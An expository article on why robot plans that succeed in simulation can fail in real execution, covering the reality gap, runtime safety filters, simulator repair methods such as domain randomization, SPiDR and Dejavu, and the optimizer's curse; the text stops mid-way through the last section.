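# Simulated success versus real execution: why a plan that passes simulation can fail under enforcement

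## What do "passing simulation" and "enforcement" mean?

A simulator is a model that predicts what a series of actions will do before anyone carries it out. Engineers use simulators to test robots, vehicles and software agents (programs that act for someone, for example by sending messages or changing files), because a failure in a simulator does no real damage. A plan passes simulation when the model predicts that it will reach its goal. The real result can still differ, either because the world doesn't behave as the model predicted or because of enforcement. Enforcement is a check that runs while the machine operates and can change or stop an action, even one that caused no trouble in the simulator.

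Suppose a robot arm must carry a metal part from a tray to a fixture at the far end of a bench, past a person who works there. The plan is what a person or program proposes before the arm moves. It can be a fixed sequence (grip, lift, swing left, lower, release) or a rule for choosing actions along the way. Roboticists call such a rule a policy. It determines what the arm does based on what it observes, such as gripping harder if the part slips.

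The simulator contains some version of the arm, the part, the bench and perhaps the person. Engineers may have written its physics by hand, or a neural network may have learned to predict from recorded data, in which case the simulator is a world model. Execution is when the real motors turn and the arm moves a real part. The enforcer sits between the plan and the motors, and can allow, change, delay or block each command before it takes effect. On a controlled machine it is usually called a safety filter, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as a supervisory scheme that monitors the system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failures. Suppose this arm's filter has a single rule: the arm may move no faster than 25 centimetres per second when it is within half a metre of a person.

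Success also needs a definition. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, tie task completion to the physical effects of actions rather than to producing a plausible action sequence. They imagine a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The gripper closes as commanded but misses the cup. The cause could be a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement, and the miss alone does not show which. Even perfect washing motions would not establish that the cup is clean.

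### The reality gap and the performance gap

To compare a simulation with real execution, researchers describe both in the same terms. A state is everything about the arm and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including joint angles, speeds, and the positions of the part and the person. An action is a command, such as a target speed for each joint. The transition model gives the next state for any state and action or, since the world is not fully predictable, the probability of each possible next state. The arm has no direct access to the state, only to its sensors, so an observation model relates states to sensor readings. A reward function scores each step.

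The expected return, written $J$, is the total score that a policy $\pi$ collects on average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor ($0 \le \gamma < 1$), which makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many runs. If the arm earns 1 for a delivered part and 0 for everything else, and we ignore discounting, $J$ is the success rate. Designers normally use $J$ to rank policies, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes as a standard assumption in the field.

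Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Its two main parts concern dynamics and perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

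$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

$T$ is the transition model, $O$ the observation model, and $D$ any measure of how far apart two predictions are. The gap is the average disagreement between what the simulator predicts and what actually follows, taken over the situations that arise in the real environment. Because the average covers only those situations, a simulator can be badly wrong about a corner of the room that the arm never enters without increasing the gap.

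The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in the two environments:

$$G_{\text{perf}}=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

A large reality gap can leave a small performance gap. Say the simulator sets the friction in the arm's joints 40% too low. Almost every state it predicts is then slightly off. But if the policy keeps measuring the arm's position and correcting it, the part may arrive 98 times in 100 in both environments. The reverse case is less comfortable. Let the simulator be exact in every respect except that a clamp on the bench is 5 millimetres taller than its model, on a route that was supposed to clear it by 3. The error affects a moment of each run and ruins all of them. What matters is whether the policy depends on the thing that the simulator has wrong, and for that reason Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the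 world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary. Transfer can succeed if the policy is robust to the differences. (Simulators leave out a great deal, from sagging batteries to bending joints.)

The performance gap means little without $J_{\text{real}}$ beside it. A policy that drops every part, both in simulation and on the bench, has a gap of zero. The survey gives minimising this gap as the objective of transfer from simulation to reality, so a useless policy would meet the objective as literally stated.

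When the plan proposes $a$ in state $s$, the enforcer outputs the command $F(s,a)$. The real arm then moves according to $T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,F(s,a))$, while a simulator without the enforcer predicts $T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)$. Even a simulator with perfect physics will be wrong wherever $F(s,a)$ differs from $a$ in a way that affects the motion. Aljalbout and colleagues list safety mechanisms among the sources of the reality gap, and give the example of the virtual wall, a software boundary that a robot may not cross. Engineers very commonly add virtual walls to real robots but not to simulated ones. This part of the gap is an unmodelled constraint, and engineers can often close it by running the same check inside the simulator.

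### Reaching the goal and being allowed to act

Engineers usually run a simulation to find out whether a plan reaches its goal. The simulation covers a whole run, predicting each state from the previous predicted state. An enforcer decides whether an action may happen now, typically checking one command at a time using current sensor readings. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) describes the mechanism in its simplest form, in which a filter evaluates the desired command at the current state, modifies it if necessary, and passes a safe command to the machine.

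*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a design that deliberately separates performance from safety. The main controller handles performance and the mission, while a completely independent runtime check handles safety. An enforcer of this type therefore does not check whether the part arrives. It can block a plan that would reach its goal because one movement is forbidden, and it can allow a series of permitted movements that delivers the part to the wrong fixture.

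A plan that has passed simulation can therefore end in several ways:

| Enforcer | Task | On the bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allows every action | Succeeds | The part arrives as predicted |
| Allows every action | Fails | The part is oilier than the simulated one and slips out |
| Alters an action | Succeeds | The arm slows beside the person and arrives four seconds late |
| Alters an action | Fails | The arm slows, and the fixture has closed by the time it arrives |
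| Blocks an action | Stays unfinished unless a new plan follows | The arm stops halfway, still holding the part |

Enforcement can alter an action in more than one way. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes between filters that replace the proposed action with a fallback policy's action and filters that project it, shifting it to a nearby action that satisfies the constraint. Delaying a command also counts as altering it, because conditions can change even in two seconds.

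A success rate alone hides most of the distinctions in this table. The arm that drops the part and the arm that stops for the person both score 0, though the first failed at the task and the second had its action refused. The score also doesn't show whether the refusal was correct. A false refusal blocks an action that would have done no harm and broken no rule. Suppose the arm would have passed the person at 30 centimetres per second without touching anyone. Blocking it prevented no injury, but the refusal was correct under the rule because the arm would have exceeded the limit of 25 centimetres per second. Any objection should be to the limit itself. False refusals are also hard to count, because no one can observe what a blocked action would have done. It can be simulated, but the simulator's accuracy may be what is in dispute.

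Success means completing the task, and safe success means completing it without breaking a constraint on the way. An arm that brushes the person's sleeve at full speed and then delivers the part counts as a success but not a safe success.

### Shakey and the first execution monitors

The idea of checking a plan while a machine carries it out is about as old as planning robots. From 1966 through 1972, the Artificial Intelligence Center at SRI, the Stanford Research Institute in California, worked on a mobile robot nicknamed Shakey (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that the robot's planning program, STRIPS, worked from a list of logical statements about rooms, doors and boxes. Each action had preconditions, as well as a list of statements to add and a list of statements to delete. STRIPS applied actions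 to produce one hypothetical world after another until it could prove that the goal held in the last of them. This was a simulation using logic rather than physics, and every plan STRIPS produced had passed it.

A second program, PLANEX, supervised execution. Fikes and colleagues wanted it to determine at every step whether the actions so far had produced the expected results, which part of the plan had to come next to accomplish the task, and whether the robot could carry out that part in the current state of the world. For each point in the plan, PLANEX stored the set of statements that had to be true for the remaining steps to work. After every action, it searched these sets backwards from the goal and resumed the plan at the first point where every statement was true. This let the robot skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. If there was no such point,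 PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described an imagined run in which a robot has to push three boxes together. The robot's model has the first box in the wrong position, lacks another box, and shows a closed door as open. STRIPS finds a six-step plan that works in the model. On the way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unknown one, backs off, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to its model and tries again. It then discovers that the first box is already beside the second, so PLANEX omits the push. At the closed door, the rest of the plan can't be carried out, and STRIPS finds a detour through a third room.

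PLANEX is only partly a forerunner of today's enforcers. It checked whether the next step still applied, but not whether anyone had permitted it. The closed door stops the robot because the robot cannot drive through it, and the unknown box enters the model because the robot has hit it, which is the sort of collision a safety filter exists to prevent.

### Brooks's warning and a test of it

The question came up again two decades later in evolutionary robotics, where researchers were breeding controllers by random variation and selection. This method needs so many trials that simulation is hard to avoid. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Rodney Brooks warned of "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensing and actuation are different.

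In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested a version of this in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimetres across, from careful measurements of its motors and sensors. They used the simulation to evolve small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and seeking a light. They ran evolution with no random noise in the simulation, with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and with double that amount, five times for each combination of task and noise level. Then they loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 without noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Realistic noise scored highest in both tasks, though the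 researchers assigned the scores subjectively and each average covers only five controllers.

Controllers could fail on the real robot because their simulation had too little noise or too much. One controller from the noiseless simulation always turned exactly ninety degrees, so it circled the simulated arena forever and scored well. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and, because the network was blind on one side, ran into things. One light-seeking controller from the double-noise condition relied on random jolts to push its sensor readings over a threshold. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp into the wall.

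Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulations could be accurate enough, at least for simpler cases, and so were not quite the dead end some had suggested. They cautioned that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots, and that Brooks had likely been thinking of rather different machines. They expected their approach to quickly become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

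## What do simulators get wrong, and how much can be repaired?

In the Khepera experiments, much depended on the amount of noise. An industrial arm has far more properties that a simulator can get wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the reality gap into four groups: dynamics (how things move), perception (what the sensors report), actuation (how commands become motion) and system design (how the parts of the machine work together).

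### Where the errors enter

Contact is one of the hardest parts of dynamics to simulate. When the arm's gripper closes on the metal part, its rubber pads flatten, so that a patch of rubber presses on a patch of metal. To save time, simulators often replace the patch with a few points. At each point a virtual spring and damper pushes the surfaces apart, and a friction rule determines whether they slide. In the usual rule, nothing slides while the sideways force $f_t$ is no larger than a fixed multiple of the pressing force $f_n$:

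$$|f_t|\le\mu f_n$$

In three dimensions this limit is a cone, but many simulators use a pyramid because its flat sides are quicker to compute with. If the pyramid has four sides and fits inside the cone, the friction limit is 29% too low in some directions. The coefficient $\mu$ is also constant in the model, while real friction changes with sliding speed.

Small errors in simulated friction can have large effects because a part slips once the grip can't supply the friction needed to lift it. Suppose the lift needs 9 newtons of friction and the simulated grip can supply 10, so the part never slips in simulation. If oil on the real part lowers the limit to 8, it slips every time, even though the simulator was off by only 2 newtons.

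Simulators often misrepresent the pattern of sensor noise rather than its size. Many add Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) with the same spread everywhere. If simulated depth readings have independent errors of about 2 millimetres, averaging 25 of them cuts the error to about 0.4 millimetres, and a policy trained on such readings can learn to rely on that average. A real depth camera's errors grow with distance, depend on the surface, and persist from one frame to the next, and its images have holes along the edges of objects. If a shiny part shifts every reading by 3 millimetres in the same direction, averaging 25 of them leaves the error at 3 millimetres, and the gripper closes in the wrong place.

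Actuation errors arise between the command and the movement. Most simulated motors deliver the requested torque at once. In a real motor, the current takes time to build up, and the gears must take up their slack before the joint moves, so each correction arrives after the arm's position has changed. If the arm is swinging back and forth five times a second and corrections take effect a tenth of a second late, the delay is half a cycle, and a push meant to slow the arm speeds it up. The manufacturer's firmware may also smooth commands to avoid shaking the arm at its natural frequency, or limit how fast they can change, and customers usually can't inspect it. The same command can then move the real arm differently from the simulated one, with no documentation to explain why.

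Communication delay falls under system design. In a typical simulation, simulated time stops while the policy computes its next action. On a real robot, the arm keeps moving while the camera image travels to the computer and the command travels back. At half a metre per second, a delay of 60 milliseconds puts the arm 3 centimetres past the position the policy used to choose its command. Messages can also be lost.

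Simulators also model human workers imperfectly. Simulated people usually follow set paths and react in a few simple ways, and a policy can exploit this. It may learn to pass close to a worker at the bench because the simulated worker never reaches for a dropped screw.

### What the simulator leaves out

Most of these cases are model errors, in which the simulator represents something, such as friction, but predicts it wrongly. An unmodelled constraint is a limit or precondition that holds at execution but is absent from the simulator. For example, most motor drivers contain protection logic that caps current and voltage, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulations lack these effects. Torque rises roughly in proportion to current, so if a fast lift needs 12 amperes and the driver allows 10, the joint gets about five-sixths of the torque the plan requires and the arm falls behind.

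A wrong friction value shows up in almost any recording of the arm at work, but a current cap missing from the simulator shows up only when a plan reaches it. A simulator that has matched a thousand gentle lifts may therefore fail on the first fast one. The same is true of the virtual walls mentioned earlier and of the routines, almost never included in simulations, that gradually stop a robot when messages have been missing for too long. Once an engineer adds the cap to the simulator, a mistake in its value is ordinary model error, which recordings of fast lifts can correct.

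No one can finish adding constraints, a problem researchers already met in logical planning. STRIPS, the planner on the robot Shakey, gave every action a list of preconditions. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy explained why such lists never end and called this the qualification problem. In his example, a rowboat can cross a river only if its oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Adding such conditions makes the rule nearly impossible to apply, and someone can still think of another, such as that the boat must not leak or be swallowed by a sea monster.

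McCarthy's answer was to stop listing the conditions inside the rule. For stacking blocks, he wrote:

$$\big(\forall z\;\neg\,\text{prevents}(z,\text{move}(x,y),s)\big)\;\rightarrow\;\text{on}(x,y,\text{result}(\text{move}(x,y),s))$$

If nothing prevents the move in situation $s$, block $x$ ends up on block $y$. Separate statements list what would prevent it, such as another block being in the way or the block being too heavy. Circumscription means conjecturing that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. A new fact can overturn a conclusion reached this way, unlike in ordinary logic, where adding premises never invalidates a proof.

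Someone who tests a plan in a simulator makes the same conjecture, since nothing that the programmers left out can interfere with a simulated run. McCarthy wrote that in a puzzle the conclusion can stand as if proved, because by convention a puzzle contains only what its wording and common sense imply, but that someone on a real river bank would treat it only as a hypothesis. He replied to the suggestion that probabilities would remove the difficulty by saying that people usually don't include the bridge or the sea monster among the possibilities, so these never receive a probability.

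Alderson and Doyle (2010) observed in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that simulation and rapid prototyping have made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". Safety researchers call this Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. In a 2007 conference paper, *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?*, Alderson and Doyle had already noted that the real world is typically far from ideal, so a system needs robustness to close the gap between demonstration and real-world use.

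In the 2010 paper, Alderson and Doyle define robustness only in relation to particular disturbances. A property of a system is robust to a set of disturbances if it stays the same under them, so an arm's grip may be robust to changes in friction but fragile to a late message. Alderson and Doyle also hold that making something work under ideal conditions takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it robust. This is a judgement about engineering in general, and they don't measure the fraction, but if it's right, a plan can succeed in simulation while most of the work remains to be done.

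### Correcting the simulator

The most direct repair for model error is system identification, which means estimating the simulator's parameters from recordings of the real machine. Engineers run the arm and log its commands and movements. They then replay the commands in the simulator and adjust the parameters until the simulated movements match the real ones. A suitable score is what Aljalbout and colleagues call the offline replay error:

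$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

This is the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over the $T$ steps of a recording. The parameters can include delays and control rates as well as masses and friction coefficients.

The method works only if some setting of the parameters makes the simulator behave much like the real arm. If the arm bends under load and the simulator contains only rigid bodies, no value for mass or friction will make the simulated arm bend. The fit may still look good, because a wrong friction value can partly compensate for the missing bending in the recorded movements, but the same value may predict faster movements poorly. Parameters also drift as the joints wear and the motors warm up, so even the best fit may be out of date within months.

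A learned residual model goes further by correcting the simulator's output:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+g_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator's prediction, and $g_\theta$ is a neural network trained on the differences between earlier predictions and what the real machine did. According to the survey, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained such a network to supply the forces and torques that a standard aerodynamic model misses when a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flies fast. Christiano and colleagues instead corrected the commands. They trained policies in simulation, then learned a second model that converts each simulated command into the real command that would produce the intended movement.

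A residual model can represent effects that no one has written an equation for, but it learns only from the situations in its training data. If the arm never reached the current cap during recording, the model has no examples of the cap's effect to learn from. Outside the recorded range, its corrections are extrapolations and can make a prediction worse.

Engineers can also give the policy inputs that are easier to simulate. Depth images usually transfer better than colour images because realistic colour and lighting are hard to render. Microsoft researchers combine a policy trained on demonstrations from a real robot with a smaller one that adjusts its actions. The smaller policy trains in simulation on the positions and orientations of objects, the robot's joint readings and the main policy's proposed action. It never receives an image, so the simulator need not look realistic. It does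 need another program to estimate where the objects are, and the researchers prepare it for errors in these estimates by adding noise to the simulated positions and sometimes removing them.

The obvious way to account for unmodelled constraints is to run the robot's own control and safety software in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues call this software stack alignment and warn that even a mismatched control rate, a missing filter or an unmodelled safety check can degrade performance. A virtual wall is easy to copy because it is a few lines of code that the engineers usually have. The manufacturer's hidden filters are harder to copy. Without access to the firmware, engineers must again use system identification to estimate the filters' behaviour from the outside.

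Even an exact copy of the safety code can reach different decisions if its inputs differ. In the simulator, the rule that limits the arm to 25 centimetres per second near a person may receive the person's exact position. On the bench, it depends on a detector that sometimes mistakes a coat on a chair for a person. When that happens, the real arm slows down near the coat, while the simulated arm passes it at full speed. To reproduce the slowdown, the simulator would need to include the detector's mistakes.

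A simpler option is to run the arm slowly, so that the simulator doesn't need to be as accurate. At low speed, the arm is less sensitive to motor lag, delay and errors in the modelled mass. This would slow a production line, but it may be acceptable for a first deployment.

### Training in many simulators at once

The repairs so far aim at one accurate simulator. Domain randomization starts from the admission that some values will stay unknown. Engineers choose ranges for friction, mass, lighting, delay and so on, draw many settings from those ranges, and train one policy on all of them. If $\xi$ is one setting and $\mu$ the distribution from which engineers draw it, the training objective is the average return:

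$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

Researchers hope that the real environment will resemble one of the many simulated ones. They have used the method for four-legged walking, handling objects with robotic fingers, and champion-level drone racing.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, tested which simulation settings should vary. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The model is built around a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on five two-armed tasks: ringing a bell, placing a cup, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and handling two bottles. Each task and training condition had 100 simulated demonstrations. They then tested the policies on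 a real robot without training them on any real data. The study included more than 10,000 real trials, with changes to the table covering, lighting, objects, clutter and positions of things.

In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues varied five features of the training scenes, first one at a time and then in combination. The percentages below are averages over the five tasks. The simulated tests used scenes with features that were absent from training.

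| Varied during training | Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes | Success on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that geometric variation strengthens the link between the policy's visual input and its movements. This is plausible because a policy trained with only one table height can learn to reach for a place in the image without locating the object. Changing the camera position at every simulation step, instead of once per run, raised real-world success by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task. Doing the same with the background added 2 to 13 points.

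The averages combine tasks with very different results. With all five features varied, the bell policy succeeded in 54% of simulated tests and 49.7% of real ones. For the hammer, the figures were 49% and 11.5%. The hammer's larger drop may be because hitting a block with a tool depends on grip and contact in a way that pressing a bell doesn't, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

More realistic rendering also raised real-world success, but going from the middle to the highest of three quality levels added little. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues deliberately distorted gravity, friction and bounciness, and found that restoring realistic physics helped less than improving the images. This comparison may understate the importance of physics, because these policies learned by copying demonstrations, and bad physics could affect them only through those demonstrations. A policy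 that learns by trial and error in the simulator would be more exposed to physics errors.

Reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises in the simulator and is rewarded for success, brought the largest gains. For this comparison, Jin and colleagues changed the model's output layer and retrained it on demonstrations, which gave an average real success rate of 5.6%. Reinforcement learning raised that rate to 33.4% in unvaried scenes and 42.8% in randomized ones. Simulated success rose faster, from 18.4% to 53.4% and then 70.8%, so the performance gap grew from about 13 points to 20 and then 28 even as the real robot improved. Part of the widening may be due to the policy adapting to the simulator's errors.

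Randomization has limits that better ranges won't remove. It varies only what someone has made into a parameter, so it never produces McCarthy's sea monster or a virtual wall that nobody included. Han and Feng (2026) point out in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that very wide ranges can make training unstable. They also prove that a policy with no information about its current environment must sometimes be suboptimal. Suppose that in the same state one environment calls for a firm grip and another for a gentle one, and that the wrong choice lowers expected return by at least $\delta$. A policy that grips firmly with probability $p$ loses at least $(1-p)\delta$ in the first and $p\delta$ in the second. One of these is always at least $\delta/2$, however much training data there is. Han and Feng's remedy is a network that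 infers the environment from recent experience, along with a policy that acts cautiously at first and takes more risk as the estimate improves.

### Making uncertainty count as a cost

An average over simulators can also hide danger. Many safety problems require maximising the return $J(\pi)$ while keeping the expected total cost $C(\pi)$, such as the number of collisions, at or below a budget $d$. Suppose half of the randomized simulators predict no collisions for a policy and the other half predict 0.2 per run. The average of 0.1 satisfies a budget of 0.1, but if the real bench resembles the second half, the policy will collide twice as often as the budget allows.

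As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tackle this by tightening the constraint wherever the simulators are unreliable. They begin with an upper bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,D_W\big(T_\xi,T_{\text{real}}\big)(s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the average simulated cost. In the second term, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the simulated prediction of the next state into the real one. This distance is averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation. $L_C$ limits how sharply the future cost can change between neighbouring states. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equals 99, so a small error at each step can add a lot to the bound.

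No one can calculate the second term in advance, because it requires the real transition model. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. At each training step, the program gives the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different settings and compares their predictions $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ for the next state. It adds up the variances of the predictions over the components $j$ of the state, such as each joint's angle and speed, and charges the policy for the total:

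$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\text{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

The policy then trains as usual, with $\tilde{c}$ in place of $c$ and the same budget $d$. This changes little where the simulators agree, but where their predictions diverge, such as when a walking robot is about to stumble, the action uses up some of the budget even if no simulator predicts harm. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

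As and colleagues prove that the resulting policy meets the budget in the real environment, provided that some policy satisfies the stricter constraint and the charge is at least as large as the true worst-case error term. A charge based on disagreement between the simulators is large enough only if $\lambda$ is suitable and the mismatch is bounded, and it works best when the real environment is close to the simulated ones. It can miss an error that all the simulators share. If none of them includes the current cap, their predictions can match exactly for a lift that the real motor can't perform, and the charge will be zero. SPiDR therefore handles uncertainty about known parameters much better than it handles unmodelled constraints.

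Within those limits, the real tests went well. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the robot. SPiDR satisfied the safety constraints on both. Ordinary domain randomization satisfied them in simulation but violated them by a wide margin on the real machines. SPiDR also improved the car's performance, because its slower policy stopped overshooting the target. A rival method called RAMU, with its default settings, followed commands in about 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The samples are small, and SPiDR's added penalty can keep a policy away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

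### Testing a policy on another policy's data

SPiDR's guarantee depends on how well its simulators cover real conditions. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) removes that dependence with Dejavu, a method that trains each new policy in simulation and tests it on real data before it runs. Dejavu needs another policy that is already operating safely. A policy is "safe" if its expected discounted cost is no higher than a limit, so individual runs may exceed that limit.

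Recordings of the old policy can reveal something about the new one if both sometimes choose the same actions. Suppose the old policy swings left in 40% of cases and the candidate would do so in 60%. Each recorded left swing then counts 1.5 times. Over a series of steps the weights multiply:

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde{\pi}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the old policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ the candidate. Multiplying each recorded cost by its weight gives, on average, the cost that the candidate would incur. This technique, importance sampling, fails for actions that the old policy never takes, because there are no recorded costs to reweight. Products of many ratios can also become very large. The training method that Tangri and Calliess use therefore penalises candidates that differ greatly from the old policy.

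The program then uses imaginary bets to test whether the recordings are sufficient evidence. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each recording that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The capital grows when the reweighted cost is low and shrinks when it is high. The candidate passes if the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.05$. If the true average cost is at or above the limit, the odds are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches this threshold is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds however often the program checks the result, so it can stop collecting data as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

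A company that updates its robots for years will run many such tests, and the risks add up. Tangri and Calliess divide a total risk allowance among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never sum to more than one, and they reuse a successful test's share for later tests. In their experiments the allowance is 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. The probability that any policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%.

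That figure assumes that costs are bounded, that the weights stay under a known maximum, and that the candidate was not trained on the data used to test it. It also assumes that the runs are independent and that starting conditions and physical behaviour don't change over time. A worn gearbox violates the last assumption, and Tangri and Calliess name changing conditions as a problem for future work. The figure does not assume that the simulator is accurate, but a bad simulator produces candidates that are unsafe or only just safe. An unsafe candidate has at most a small chance of passing, and a barely safe one needs far more data. When the recorded costs vary widely, halving the margin below the limit can roughly quadruple the number of runs required.

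Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated benchmarks, with 20 training runs on each and no physical robot. One simulator stood in for the real world, and a second, deliberately optimistic one was used for training. Dejavu kept violations within the promised rate on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. On two of the benchmarks, the methods that used production data had a budget of 10 million steps, which would take a real arm more than eleven days of nonstop operation even at ten steps per second.

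Real recordings can also capture constraints that the simulator leaves out. If a virtual wall was active while the old policy ran, and the logs include the commands the policy proposed, the data reflect the wall's effects. However, the test still measures only safety cost, so a candidate that drives the arm up to the wall and stays there may pass because it hits nothing and hurts no one, even though it delivers no parts.

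## Why does a search for the best plan find the simulator's errors?

Even after all these repairs, a simulator still has errors, and they do more damage when a program uses the simulator's scores to choose among many plans. A plan can get the highest score because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the score alone doesn't show which. If an engineer writes one plan and simulates it, an unbiased simulator is as likely to underrate the plan as to overrate it. But if a program simulates a thousand plans and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high.

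### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a program has ten plans for carrying the metal part, and each would deliver it in 60% of real runs. The simulator's estimates of their success rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the program picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 75%, but the arm will still deliver the part in only 60% of real runs. The highest estimate averages about 85% with 100 plans and about 92% with 1,000.

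In symbols, let the estimate for plan $i$ be $\hat{J}_i=J_i+\sigma z_i$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and each $z_i$ is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. If $i^*$ is the plan with the highest estimate and all $n$ plans are equally good, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}_{i^*}-J_{i^*}\big]=\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1,\dots,z_n)\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

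The excess grows slowly with the number of plans but in proportion to $\sigma$. Halving the simulator's error would cut the excess for 1,000 plans from 0.32 to 0.16. To get the same reduction by searching less, the program would have to stop after about eleven plans.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. The effect is weaker when the options differ in value, as real options usually do. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for a choice among three options, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error. If the three are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations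 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) A planner that keeps refining its best candidates tends to produce many that are nearly equal, and the curse is strongest in that case.

Besides inflating the predicted success rate, the curse can lead the program to choose a worse plan if the simulator is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose careful plans really succeed 80% of the time, and the simulator's error about them has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Fast plans really succeed 65% of the time, but fast movements are harder to simulate, so the standard deviation is 10 points. If the program tries ten plans of each kind, it chooses a fast one about 30% of the time. If it tries a hundred of each, it chooses a fast one about 90% of the time. The real success rate of the chosen plan drops from about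 75% to about 67%, while the predicted rate goes up.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before comparing the estimates, the analyst pulls each one towards the value that seemed likely beforehand, and pulls harder where the error is larger:

$$\tilde{J}_i=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,\big(\hat{J}_i-m\big)$$

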